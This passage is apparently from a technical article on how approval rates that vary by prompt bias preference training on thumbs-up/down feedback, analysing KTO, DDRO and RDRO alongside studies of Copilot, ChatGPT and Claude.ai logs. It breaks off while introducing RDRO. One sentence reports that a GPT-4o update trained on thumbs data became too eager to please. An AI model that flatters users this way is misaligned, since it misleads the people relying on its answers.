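# Approval rates that vary by prompt, and the bias they cause in training on binary feedback

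## Binary feedback and the approval rate of a prompt

Binary feedback is training data for language models in which each response is marked approved or not approved. A familiar example is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer. Developers use these marks to adjust a model after its initial training, so that it gives more of the kinds of responses people approve of and fewer of the others. But approval depends on the prompt as well as the response. A request for a birthday poem may earn a thumbs-up for nearly anything the model writes, while a request to find an obscure bug in a large program may earn mostly thumbs-downs. Several training methods nevertheless use the same number for every prompt when they should use each prompt's own approval rate.

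### From a log to a training set

Binary feedback comes from a log of conversations. A user types a prompt, the model samples one of many possible responses, and the user presses a button to rate it or, far more often, doesn't. In the simplest case, the developer discards the unrated conversations and keeps a list of records, each with a prompt, a response and a label. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for a library of training methods, gives an example with the prompt "The sky is", the completion "blue." and the label True. The library's name for this format is "unpaired preference". *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of alignment data, uses "point-wise" for labels that attach to a single prompt and response.

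In paired preference data, the usual kind in academic datasets, an annotator instead sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt's difficulty affects both responses, so its effect largely cancels out in the comparison. A single thumbs-down, by contrast, could reflect either a poor response or a hard prompt.

A log seldom contains a second response to the same prompt, because people phrase their requests in their own words, but the single records are still useful. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which trains a model directly on binary labels. In one test they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%, and the resulting model still beat one trained on the full set of pairs.

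Companies train on logs like these. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal built from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release because the model had become too eager to please. Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the Meta AI chatbot, labelling a response 1 if it received the heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so a 0 usually means that the user pressed nothing.

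### Four rates that a log mixes together

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call this assignment the model's *policy*. The *reference policy*, $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, is the model as it stood before the training step in question, with $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response. In the simplest case the same model also wrote the logged responses. The *trained policy*, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, is what training turns it into. (Many papers write π for a policy, which has nothing to do with the π(x) below.)

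The *approval probability* of a response, $a(x,y)$, is the probability that a user who judges response $y$ to prompt $x$ approves of it. Its average over the responses that the reference policy gives is the *approval rate* of the prompt:

$$\pi(x) = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, a(x,y).$$

Papers often write a prompt's approval rate as $p(+ \mid x)$. The *pooled rate*, α, is the share of approved examples in the whole dataset. The *feedback propensity* is the probability that a user leaves any feedback, whatever they think of the response.

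An example with invented numbers helps to distinguish these. Suppose a log contains only two prompts, a request for a poem and a request to fix a bug, and the model has two possible responses to each prompt.

| | Poem prompt | Bug prompt | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses sent | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Better response: share of samples, $a(x,y)$ | 75%, 0.9 | 20%, 0.8 | |
| Worse response: share of samples, $a(x,y)$ | 25%, 0.5 | 80%, 0.05 | |
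| Approval rate π(x) | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Feedback propensity | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Thumbs-up / thumbs-down | 80 / 20 | 60 / 240 | 140 / 260 |
| Pooled rate α | | | 0.35 |

Neither prompt has an approval rate close to 0.35. The pooled rate α is below one half only because people with a bug press the buttons three times as often as people who want poems. If both groups pressed them equally often, α would be 0.5, even if everyone's opinion of each response stayed the same.

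If a developer counts silence as a 0, as Han and colleagues did, the poem prompt in the table has 80 positives in 10,000 and the bug prompt has 60. These counts are almost the same, although users approve of the poems four times as often, because the positive share is now the product of approval and propensity. (Han and colleagues present the heart only as a proxy for satisfaction.) If annoyed users also press more readily than contented ones, the labels on a prompt no longer reflect π(x) even when the developer drops the silent cases.

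Of the four quantities, α is by far the easiest to obtain, because it is the number of approvals divided by the total number of labels. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) calculates it this way for a public dataset with 6,088 approved and 9,644 disapproved responses, and gets 0.39. Counting labels doesn't give π(x), the approval rate of a single prompt. When a prompt occurs once, the observed share of approvals is either 0 or 1, and neither is a sensible estimate of a rate like 0.8. Avoiding this problem is a large part of the appeal of using α for every prompt.

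### The mixture identity

Sort the responses to one prompt by their label. The approved ones follow a distribution $p^+(y \mid x)$, the disapproved ones a distribution $p^-(y \mid x)$, and Bayes' rule gives both. The probability of response $y$ given approval is the probability of sampling it, times the probability that a user then approves, divided by the overall probability of approval on that prompt:

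$$p^+(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, a(x,y)}{\pi(x)}, \qquad p^-(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\bigl(1 - a(x,y)\bigr)}{1 - \pi(x)}.$$

Multiply the first equation by π(x) and the second by 1 − π(x), then add them. The terms in $a(x,y)$ cancel, which leaves

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\, p^+(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - \pi(x)\bigr)\, p^-(y \mid x).$$

So the reference policy is a mixture of the approved and disapproved distributions, and the prompt's approval rate is the weight on the approved one. In the table, the worse poem makes up 25% of all samples, about 16% of approved poems and 62.5% of disapproved ones. The approval rate is 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.156 + 0.2 × 0.625 ≈ 0.25.

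*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) starts from this identity. The identity requires no theory of human preference and holds for any pattern of approval, but it does require that the reference policy wrote the responses. If an earlier model wrote the logged responses, the identity describes that model instead. Some developers may also build binary data by splitting pairs, so that every prompt comes with one approved and one disapproved response. This fixes the approval rate at one half for every prompt, so the rate isn't evidence of how often users would approve of the model's own responses.

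The formula for $p^+$ multiplies a response's probability under the reference policy by $a(x,y)/\pi(x)$, so the effect of a given approval probability depends on the prompt's approval rate. For a response that 60% of users would approve of, the factor is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 on the poem prompt and 0.6/0.2 = 3 on the bug prompt. The response is therefore less common among approved poems than among all poems from the reference policy, but three times as common among approved responses to the bug prompt as among all responses to it.

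Training methods usually express such factors as rewards. The standard objective is to maximise the average reward of the model's responses minus β times a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The constant β sets the price of moving. Several methods dispense with a separate reward and read one off the policy itself. This *implicit reward* is

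$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. With β = 0.1, a common default, doubling the probability of a response gives it an implicit reward of about 0.07.

If training makes the policy equal to $p^+$, the implicit reward is β log $a(x,y)$ − β log π(x). The second term depends only on the prompt. The response with 60% approval therefore has an implicit reward of about −0.03 on the poem prompt and +0.11 on the bug prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues show more generally that, at the optimum, the implicit reward equals the true reward minus β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the factor that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. If the true reward is β log $a(x,y)$, then Z(x) equals π(x).

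### Which prompts fill which set

So far the comparison has been between responses to one prompt. Bayes' rule applies to the prompts as well. Let $p(x)$ be the share of prompt $x$ among all labelled records. Its shares of the thumbs-up set and of the thumbs-down set are then

$$p(x \mid +) = p(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{\alpha}, \qquad p(x \mid -) = p(x)\,\frac{1 - \pi(x)}{1 - \alpha}.$$

Relative to its share of the log, a prompt is overrepresented in the thumbs-up set if its approval rate is above α, and in the thumbs-down set if its rate is below α. If the poem and bug prompts receive equal numbers of labels, with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 as before, the poem prompt supplies 80% of the thumbs-ups and 20% of the thumbs-downs, and the bug prompt supplies the rest. With the unequal propensities in the table, bug reports supply 43% of the thumbs-ups and 92% of the thumbs-downs.

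Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe the same situation with a deployed model that writes well but codes badly. Its thumbs-up data comes mostly from writing prompts, and its thumbs-down data mostly from coding prompts. They also produced such an imbalance from real responses, using gpt-3.5-turbo's answers in UltraFeedback, a public collection of scored responses. They counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and any lower score as a thumbs-down. Prompts from UltraChat, ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct had a fairly balanced mix of the two, while prompts from FLAN and from question-answering sets had a much smaller share of thumbs-ups. GPT-4 assigned the scores, so differences in temperament between groups of users did not cause the imbalance.

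The usual remedy for unbalanced labels doesn't correct for differences in approval rate between prompts. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation advises giving more weight to the rarer label until the weighted ratio of approved to disapproved examples is between 1:1 and 4:3. In the log with equal numbers of poem and bug labels, the ratio is already 1:1, so a developer who follows the advice leaves the weights unchanged, and four fifths of the thumbs-downs still concern bugs.

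The formulas also show that the two sets contain the same mix of prompts, with $p(x \mid +)$ equal to $p(x)$ for every prompt, only if π(x) equals α for every prompt. Takahashi and colleagues assume that both sets have the same prompt distribution. For a log of the model's own responses, this is equivalent to assuming a constant approval rate.

### How much a thumbs-down counts against a response

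OpenAI remarks that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong," but on the bug prompt something goes wrong four times in five on average, because the model mostly samples the worse response. A thumbs-down there adds little information. In the formula for $p^-$, disapproval multiplies the probability of a response by (1 − $a(x,y)$)/(1 − π(x)). Since $a(x,y)$ cannot fall below zero, this factor is at most 1/(1 − π(x)), which is 1.25 on the bug prompt and 5 on the poem prompt. Even a response to the bug prompt that every user dislikes is therefore only a quarter more common among the disapproved responses than among all responses.

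A thumbs-down is therefore weak evidence against a particular response when the prompt is hard, but it can be strong evidence when the prompt is easy. ("Hard" here covers any cause of a low approval rate, including users who are hard to please.) The answer to the bug report may well be bad, but so are most of the model's answers to that prompt, and the label does little to distinguish this one from them. A thumbs-up, in contrast, can be strong evidence for a response to a hard prompt but is weak evidence on an easy one. A particular bug fix can be up to five times as common among approved responses to its prompt as among all responses to it, while a particular poem can be at most 1.25 times as common.

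If we replace both rates with the pooled value of 0.5, the ceiling becomes 2 for every label on every prompt. That is too high for the thumbs-down on the bug fix and too low for the thumbs-down on the poem. Higuchi and Suzuki make this kind of substitution when they assume a constant rate.

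## How approval varies by topic, difficulty and user in deployed logs

The harm in assuming one approval rate for all prompts depends on how widely approval varies among real users. Outsiders can seldom check this because companies usually keep their conversation logs private. The most direct public evidence comes from Microsoft's *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which uses a random sample of about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. In each conversation, the user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once.

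### Which tasks earn a thumbs-up

The researchers wanted to know what kinds of work people do with AI, so they had GPT-4o sort the conversations into 332 work activities from O\*NET, an occupational database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. GPT-4o labelled each conversation once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the chatbot did. If someone asks how to print a document, for example, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the chatbot's action is to train others to use equipment. For each activity, the researchers divided the number of conversations with a thumbs-up by the number with either a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

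Every activity that appeared in at least 1% of the rated conversations had a positive share of at least 50%. Users approved most often of help with writing and editing, research on subjects such as health and law, and evaluating or buying goods. They approved least often of help with data analysis and visual design, which together accounted for ten of the fifteen lowest-rated activities. The margin of error for an activity with 1,000 conversations is about three percentage points, so the order of activities with similar ratings could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why so many design and analysis tasks ranked at the bottom.

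Approval also depended on the chatbot's role within a topic. Tomlinson and colleagues found that people were less satisfied when Copilot supported or advised them directly than when it helped them support or advise someone else. Approval rates could differ between a request for comforting words and a request for help with a letter to a grieving friend, even though both might well have the same topic label.

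This matters because an activity's rate is an average over many prompts. The variance of approval rates across prompts has two parts:

$$\text{Var}\,\pi(x) = \text{Var}\,(\text{average rate of each activity}) + \text{average variance within activities}.$$

Microsoft's data bears only on the first part. The second can't be negative, so the differences between activities understate the differences between prompts. Labelling errors probably shrink the measured differences between activities further, because conversations assigned to the wrong activity tend to pull the activities' rates towards each other. On 100 test conversations, GPT-4o's agreement with three human annotators ranged from 0.34 to 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.41 to 0.58.

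### Three causes of a low share

A task can have a low share of thumbs-ups because the model does it badly, because its users are stricter, or because dissatisfied users are especially likely to rate responses to that task. Tomlinson and colleagues warn that their rated sample may not represent overall success, since some users may give feedback more readily and some tasks may elicit more of it. They add that users who perform some tasks might be "inherently more critical" than others.

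A weak model and strict users both lower π(x) itself, so either one breaks the assumption of a constant rate. Selective clicking leaves π(x) alone and distorts the labels. To see by how much, let $\pi_g$ be the approval rate for a group of prompts $g$, and let $c_g^+$ and $c_g^-$ be the probabilities that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user press a button. Suppose that satisfied users only ever press thumbs-up and dissatisfied users only thumbs-down. Thumbs-ups then arrive in proportion to $\pi_g c_g^+$ and thumbs-downs in proportion to $(1-\pi_g)c_g^-$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of a thumbs-up among the labels, where $s_g$ is the observed positive share:

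$$\frac{s_g}{1-s_g} = \frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g} \times \frac{c_g^+}{c_g^-}.$$

If satisfied and dissatisfied users both click less on one task by the same factor, the ratio of their click rates stays the same, and so does the share of thumbs-ups. But suppose users approve of 80% of poems and 80% of bug fixes. If satisfied and dissatisfied users click equally often on poems, 80% of the poem labels are thumbs-ups. If dissatisfied users click four times as often as satisfied ones on bug fixes, the odds of a thumbs-up fall from 4:1 to 1:1, and only half of the bug-fix labels are thumbs-ups. The log would show a 30-point gap between the two tasks, even though users approve of the responses equally often.

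Microsoft's researchers asked a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to read each conversation and judge whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. Activities with higher completion rates tended to have higher shares of thumbs-ups. The correlation was 0.83 when they grouped conversations by the user's goal and 0.76 when they grouped them by the chatbot's action. Squaring these correlations suggests that completion accounts for roughly 69% and 58% of the variation in thumbs-up share between activities. A good part of the variation therefore seems to come from how well the model performs each activity. The rest could reflect strict users, selective clicking or measurement error.

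However, users may have influenced the completion judgments too. GPT-4o-mini judged the whole conversation, including any complaints, so an irritable user might have made a verdict of failure more likely. The two measures also disagree in places. Seven of the fifteen activities with the highest completion rates involved explaining, advising or training, but these did not stand out in the same way in the thumbs data. Perhaps users judged these activities more strictly than GPT-4o-mini did, or perhaps they seldom rate a sound explanation.

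The other check used a second sample of about 100,000 conversations, drawn without regard to feedback. Across activities, completion rates in this sample and the rated one had a correlation above 0.9. This is decent evidence that selective clicking isn't the main cause of the ranking. If 30% of data-analysis conversations failed and users clicked twice as often after a failure, failures would make up 46% of the rated data-analysis conversations. If this happened with data analysis but not with writing, the completion rates in the two samples would be less closely correlated.

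The check is weaker evidence about the level of approval. If users clicked twice as often after failures as after successes in every activity, completion rates would be lower throughout the rated sample, but the correlation could stay high. The check also doesn't cover parts of satisfaction that have little to do with completing the task, such as tone or length. Those parts may be large, since the correlation between a thumbs-up and a completed task was only 0.28 at the level of single conversations. Averaging over a thousand or more conversations smooths out people's individual reasons for pressing a button, but a method that trains on single labels doesn't average them out this way.

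### Good and bad follow-ups on ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, though most of its evidence on satisfaction is indirect. It classified messages sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, about 1.58 million of them from over 1.1 million conversations, according to the summary *What ChatGPT Users Want*. GPT-5 read single messages, with up to ten earlier ones as context, and judged how satisfied the user was, among other things, according to co-author David Deming in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*. The rates below are therefore a classifier's judgments of what users wrote after a response, and don't depend on users clicking thumbs up or down.

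By mid-2025, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio was highest for self-expression, which includes personal reflection, and lowest for technical help and multimedia, which includes image generation. The table uses the share of good interactions as a proxy for the approval rate. Its last two columns apply the ceilings derived earlier to show the most that a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down can multiply a response's share of the responses to its prompt.

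| Topic | Good to bad | Share good | Thumbs-up ceiling, 1/π | Thumbs-down ceiling, 1/(1 − π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-expression | 7:1 | 0.875 | 1.14 | 8 |
| All topics | just over 4:1 | about 0.8 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Technical help, multimedia | about 2:1 | about 0.67 | 1.5 | 3 |

The shares of good interactions differ by about 21 points, which is enough to make the ceiling for a thumbs-down nearly three times as high for self-expression as for technical help. The ceiling for a thumbs-up hardly changes. When users like most of what they get, assuming a constant approval rate mostly distorts the thumbs-downs.

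Selective feedback could produce the entire gap. By the odds formula, this would happen if the feedback rate of dissatisfied users, divided by that of satisfied users, were 3.5 times as high for technical help as for self-expression. That isn't absurd, since someone whose program now runs may leave without replying, while someone whose program still crashes has to come back and say so. A person who has been talking about a bad week is perhaps more likely to say thanks. Replacing thumbs with follow-up messages therefore still misses the users who stay silent, but changes which users those are.

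The paper also compares messages by intent. "Asking" messages seek information or advice, and "Doing" messages request an output such as a paragraph or a piece of code. In a passage quoted by National Review, the paper reports that both the classifier and direct user feedback rated Asking messages higher. This doesn't show whether the two measures agree on the size of the difference, or whether thumbs ratings would reproduce the 7:1 and 2:1 ratios for individual topics.

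The findings on topic and intent partly overlap. Deming reports that about 80% of multimedia messages are Doing, compared with about 10% of messages that seek information, so some of the low rating for multimedia may reflect the low rating for Doing. But technical help is an even mixture of Asking and Doing and has about the same low ratio as multimedia, so intent alone is unlikely to explain both ratios.

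A more basic worry is that the classifier may mislabel conversations. It was validated on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the methodology, points out that human annotators barely agreed with each other about interaction quality, with a kappa of 0.13, compared with 0.46 for conversation topics. If the resulting errors are unrelated to topic, they shrink the measured differences, and the true gap is wider than the table suggests. But the errors may well be related to topic. For example, the classifier could mistake a pasted error message for a complaint when the user is only moving on to the next step, and such messages are far more common in technical help than in conversations about relationships.

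Even if every ratio were reliable, the pooled rate α would go out of date. Technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to about 5% in a year, while multimedia grew. A shift in the mix of topics changes α even if users would rate each response the same way.

### A reaction to every response

Asking people to react to every response can reduce the problem of silence. In the *ThoughtTrace* (2026) study, participants chatted with an AI as they normally would and wrote down their thoughts, including where and why each response satisfied them or didn't. Explicit affirmation was the most common type of reaction, and its share ranged only from 69.3% to 75.6% across conversation topics.

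This is the best evidence here for a roughly constant rate. If we treat affirmation as approval, the ceiling for a thumbs-down ranges only from about 3.3 to 4.1, compared with 3 to 8 in the ChatGPT figures. It also fits the suspicion that selective feedback exaggerates the differences between topics, because most of the difference disappears when everyone has to react.

I would not conclude that approval hardly depends on topic, though, and neither should a developer. The participants had ten minutes for the task and knew that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their written thoughts. People in that position may choose easy prompts and write polite reactions, and they have less at stake than someone whose own program is broken. The other types of reaction, such as remarks on relevance or presentation, may not all be disapproval. Topics with similar average approval rates can also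 contain large differences between prompts. If a third of coding prompts had an approval rate of 0.3 and the rest had a rate of 0.9, coding as a whole would average 0.7, in line with the other topics.

### Stakes and difficulty

Logs from more recent models suggest that users are less likely to accept a response unchanged when the stakes are higher. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from April 25 to May 9, 2026, using labels assigned automatically by an Anthropic tool. It divided tasks into four tiers, from "ephemeral" tasks that are private and easy to undo to "high stakes" tasks where a mistake would have severe consequences. Users took the output without modification in 21% of ephemeral conversations and 13% of high-stakes ones. They rejected it outright in 1–2% of conversations in every tier.

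The approval rate in such a log would depend heavily on which behaviour a developer counted as approval. Unmodified use would give rates of 13% to 21%, while anything short of rejection would give 98% to 99%. Shao and colleagues also found some friction in 49.7% of conversations, but friction included useful clarification as well as failure, so it can't serve as a count of dissatisfied users. (Even the rejection figures don't make the rate constant for training purposes. At an approval rate of 99% the ceiling for a thumbs-down is 100, and at 98% it is 50.)

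The fall in unmodified use seems to reflect stricter users more than a weaker model, since people check a contract more carefully than a joke, but the data can't confirm this. The labels describe clusters of conversations, so they can't be used to follow one person from a trivial task to a serious one, and high-stakes tasks also differ from low-stakes ones in other ways. To test the labels, the researchers compared them with human judgments on ten conversations per attribute and revised the instructions until all ten matched. That is a reasonable way to write instructions, but it gives little idea of the error rate on new conversations.

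Higher-stakes conversations were also longer, averaging 12.4 turns in the highest tier and 6.5 in the lowest. Each turn is another chance to press a thumbs button, so a sample like Microsoft's, which includes only conversations with at least one thumb, probably contains too many long conversations. If long conversations are long because the early answers failed, the sample also contains too many failures.

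Difficulty is harder to measure than stakes because researchers usually infer it from the outcome. The Copilot completion rates come closest to a measure that doesn't depend on clicks. Tomlinson and colleagues averaged these rates over the activities that make up each occupation and got 74% for mathematicians, 88% for interpreters and translators, and 90% for customer service representatives. A small model judged completion, and the chatbot dates from 2024. Today's systems are far better at mathematics, so these numbers are out of date. Improvement won't necessarily even out the rates, though. If completion rose from 74% to 95% on one task and from 90% to 99% on another, the gap would shrink from 16 points to 4, but the ratio of the failure rates would grow from 2.6 to 5.

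### Differences between users

There is even less evidence about individual users. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 people in May 2023 who had given feedback through ChatGPT's interface. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34 and 63% were men, so they were far from a cross-section of the public. The survey doesn't show whether young men give feedback more often than other people, because it had no comparison group of users who never gave feedback, and respondents were recruited through technical forums, social media and a paid survey site. Men also made up about 80% of ChatGPT's early users, according to a summary by eDiscovery Today, so a 63% share doesn't show that they were especially keen to give feedback. The survey also doesn't show whether the respondents rated answers more strictly than other people would.

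*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a method for inferring a programmer's satisfaction from their next prompt, and includes a distribution of average sentiment by user. The labelling rules show why these averages are hard to interpret. A prompt counts as unsatisfied if it says something like "No, that's wrong" or leads the AI to apologise. If a developer pastes in a new error message without comment, the label is "Cannot Judge", unless the AI's last suggestion directly caused the error. Two developers with equally bad results can therefore get different scores because only one of them complains. A low average might mean that a developer is demanding, blunt, or working on an unusually difficult program.

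Using the same judge across tasks helps isolate the model's contribution, and Jung and colleagues did this, in effect, by using GPT-4's scores. The imbalance they found supports the view that the model is worse at some prompts. However, the feedback was simulated, and GPT-4 may score answers more strictly when a question has one correct answer than when a request is open-ended.

Code editors could provide better evidence from real people. Developers either accept or don't accept each line of code an assistant suggests, so nearly every suggestion gets a label, and regular users produce a great many labels. Researchers could compare the same developer's acceptance rates across programming languages and tasks, which would keep that person's strictness roughly fixed. None of the studies above includes such rates. Acceptance is also ambiguous, because people accept code they intend to rewrite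 and ignore good suggestions when they have already started typing. Comparing different developers would require several of them to judge the same suggestions. Otherwise, if one accepts 20% of suggestions and another accepts 40%, we can't tell whether the first is stricter or is working on a more difficult program.

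## How density-ratio training writes one approval rate into its loss

Higuchi and Suzuki's method, Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO), trains a policy to match $p^+(y \mid x)$, the distribution of approved responses. Suppose the reference policy gives a good and a bad response to some prompt equally often, and users approve of the good one 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. The good response then makes up 80% of the approved responses, so a model that matched this distribution would still give the bad one 20% of the time.

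With unlimited data, a developer could reach the same target by fine-tuning the model to imitate only the thumbs-up responses. This works at any approval rate, because the approved responses to a prompt are samples from that prompt's $p^+$. But it ignores the thumbs-downs, which also contain information about $p^+$ and make up most of some datasets. DDRO uses both labels and needs an approval rate to combine them.

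### From the mixture identity to a loss

The mixture identity connects the thumbs-downs to $p^+$. Dividing it by $p^+$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{p^-(y \mid x)}{p^+(y \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/p^+(y \mid x) - \pi(x)}{1 - \pi(x)}.$$

A developer can calculate $p_{\text{ref}}$ for any response but seldom knows π(x). Higuchi and Suzuki's Assumption 3.2 fills the gap by setting $p(+ \mid x)$ equal to a constant $t$ for every prompt. With $t$ in place of π(x), and the trained policy in place of $p^+$, the formula becomes

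$$g_\theta(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/p_\theta(y \mid x) - t}{1 - t}.$$

If every prompt's approval rate is $t$, then $g_\theta$ equals the true ratio $g^* = p^-/p^+$ exactly when the trained policy equals $p^+$. In the example, $t$ is 0.5 and the good response has $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.5$ and $p^+ = 0.8$, so the formula gives (0.625 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.25. This matches the true ratio, because the good response makes up 20% of the disapproved responses and 80% of the approved ones.

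Training then has to bring $g_\theta$ close to $g^*$, although nobody knows $g^*$. DDRO does this with a *Bregman divergence*. Take a convex function $f$, draw its tangent at $g_\theta$, and measure how far the curve lies above the tangent at $g^*$:

$$\text{Breg}_f(g^* \,\|\, g_\theta) = f(g^*) - f(g_\theta) - f'(g_\theta)(g^* - g_\theta).$$

For a strictly convex $f$, this distance is zero only when the two ratios agree. DDRO averages it over the approved responses. The term $f(g^*)$ is the same for every policy, so the developer can drop it. That leaves one term with the unknown $g^*$, and its average over approved responses equals the average of $f'(g_\theta)$ over disapproved responses, because $p^+$ times $p^-/p^+$ is $p^-$. The loss is therefore

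$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p^+}\bigl[f'(g_\theta)\,g_\theta - f(g_\theta)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{p^-}\bigl[f'(g_\theta)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The developer can estimate both averages directly from the labelled responses. Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, describe this as a general framework that unifies several older ways of estimating a ratio of two distributions.

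In practice DDRO uses the logistic case, $f(g) = g \log g - (1+g)\log(1+g)$, for which the loss simplifies to

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p^+}\bigl[\log(1 + g_\theta)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{p^-}\bigl[\log(1 + 1/g_\theta)\bigr].$$

This is the ordinary loss for a classifier that tells disapproved responses from approved ones, with $g_\theta$ as its odds of disapproval. Unusually, the classifier has no parameters of its own. Its odds are computed from the language model's probabilities using the formula that contains $t$, so an error in $t$ causes an error in what the language model learns.

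### What the guarantee covers

An estimator is *statistically consistent* if it gets as close as you like to the truth as the amount of data grows. Many methods for training on preferences lack this property because they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a score and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. To fit these preferences, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible however much data is collected.

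Higuchi and Suzuki's proof that DDRO is consistent uses Assumption 3.2, which restricts preferences by requiring users to approve of bug fixes and birthday poems at the same average rate. They nevertheless describe DDRO as consistent "regardless of the underlying preference structure", and write in a summary for lay readers that it avoids "potentially restrictive assumptions" about human preferences. These descriptions are fair for the responses to a single prompt, where $a(x,y)$ can follow any pattern. But if approval rates vary between prompts, a policy equal to $p^+$ no longer gives the correct ratio, and the target of training is some other policy.

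The proof also gives a bound on the error with finite data. Takahashi and colleagues restate it in a form that, with $t$ for the constant rate, reads

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\bigl[(p_{\hat\theta} - p^+)^2\bigr]\Bigr] \le \frac{2(1-t)^2}{t^2 m_+^2\, \mu}\Bigl[\inf_\theta L(\theta) + 4C\bigl(R_N + R_M\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The left side is the expected squared difference between the probabilities that the trained policy and $p^+$ assign to an approved response. On the right, $\inf_\theta L(\theta)$ is the smallest loss that any policy of this type could reach. $L$ includes the constant $f(g^*)$, so this term is zero if the model is flexible enough to represent $p^+$. $R_N$ and $R_M$ are *Rademacher complexities*, which measure how well the model could fit random labels on $N$ approved and $M$ disapproved examples. In Takahashi and colleagues' comparison, these complexities shrink in proportion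 to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/\sqrt{M}$. The constant $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature of $f$, $C$ measures how sharply the divergence can change, and $m_+$ is the smallest nonzero probability that $p^+$ assigns to any response.

So with a flexible enough model and enough labels, the error goes to zero, but $m_+$ makes the bound very large. A response of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the bound contains a factor of about $10^{60}$. A squared difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below 1. If the complexities shrink like $1/\sqrt{N}$, that would take something like $10^{120}$ labels. The guarantee therefore doesn't help in judging a model trained on ten thousand labels.

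### Why DDRO needed stabilising

Higuchi and Suzuki found that the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each training step, sometimes spiked. The logistic loss may explain why. If $t$ = 0.5 and $u = p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, then the loss on an approved response is, up to a constant, −log $u$, the same as in plain imitation. The loss on a disapproved response is −log(1 − $u$/2), which goes to infinity, as does its slope, when $u$ approaches 2.

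In general, the limit on $u$ is $1/t$. Above it, $g_\theta$ is negative, which is impossible for a ratio of probabilities. If every prompt has approval rate $t$, then $p^+$ never exceeds the limit, because $p^+/p_{\text{ref}}$ is $a(x,y)/t$ and the approval probability $a(x,y)$ can't exceed 1. But a policy can come close to the limit on a disapproved response during training, for example because it is learning to imitate an approved response with similar wording.

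To limit the spikes, Higuchi and Suzuki added a transformation based on the softplus function, log(1 + $e^z$), whose slope always lies between 0 and 1. This keeps the gradient small, but the proof covers the policy that minimises the original loss. At that minimum, the gradients from the approved and disapproved examples cancel exactly. A transformation that weakens one more than the other can move the point where they cancel away from $p^+$, even if every prompt has the same approval rate. Takahashi and colleagues therefore call the transformation a heuristic and warn that it may not match the theory.

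They also tested the stabilised version by training a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The gradients were small, but the trained policy moved far from the reference policy on both approved and disapproved responses. A KL penalty would normally limit this movement, but Higuchi and Suzuki leave the KL term out of the gradient calculation, again for stability, so increasing the penalty wouldn't pull the policy back.

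### RDRO and the bounded ratio

Takahashi and colleagues' own method, Relative Density Ratio Optimization (RDRO), avoids the wall by estimating a different ratio. Instead of comparing disapproved responses with approved ones, it compares approved responses with the whole mixture:

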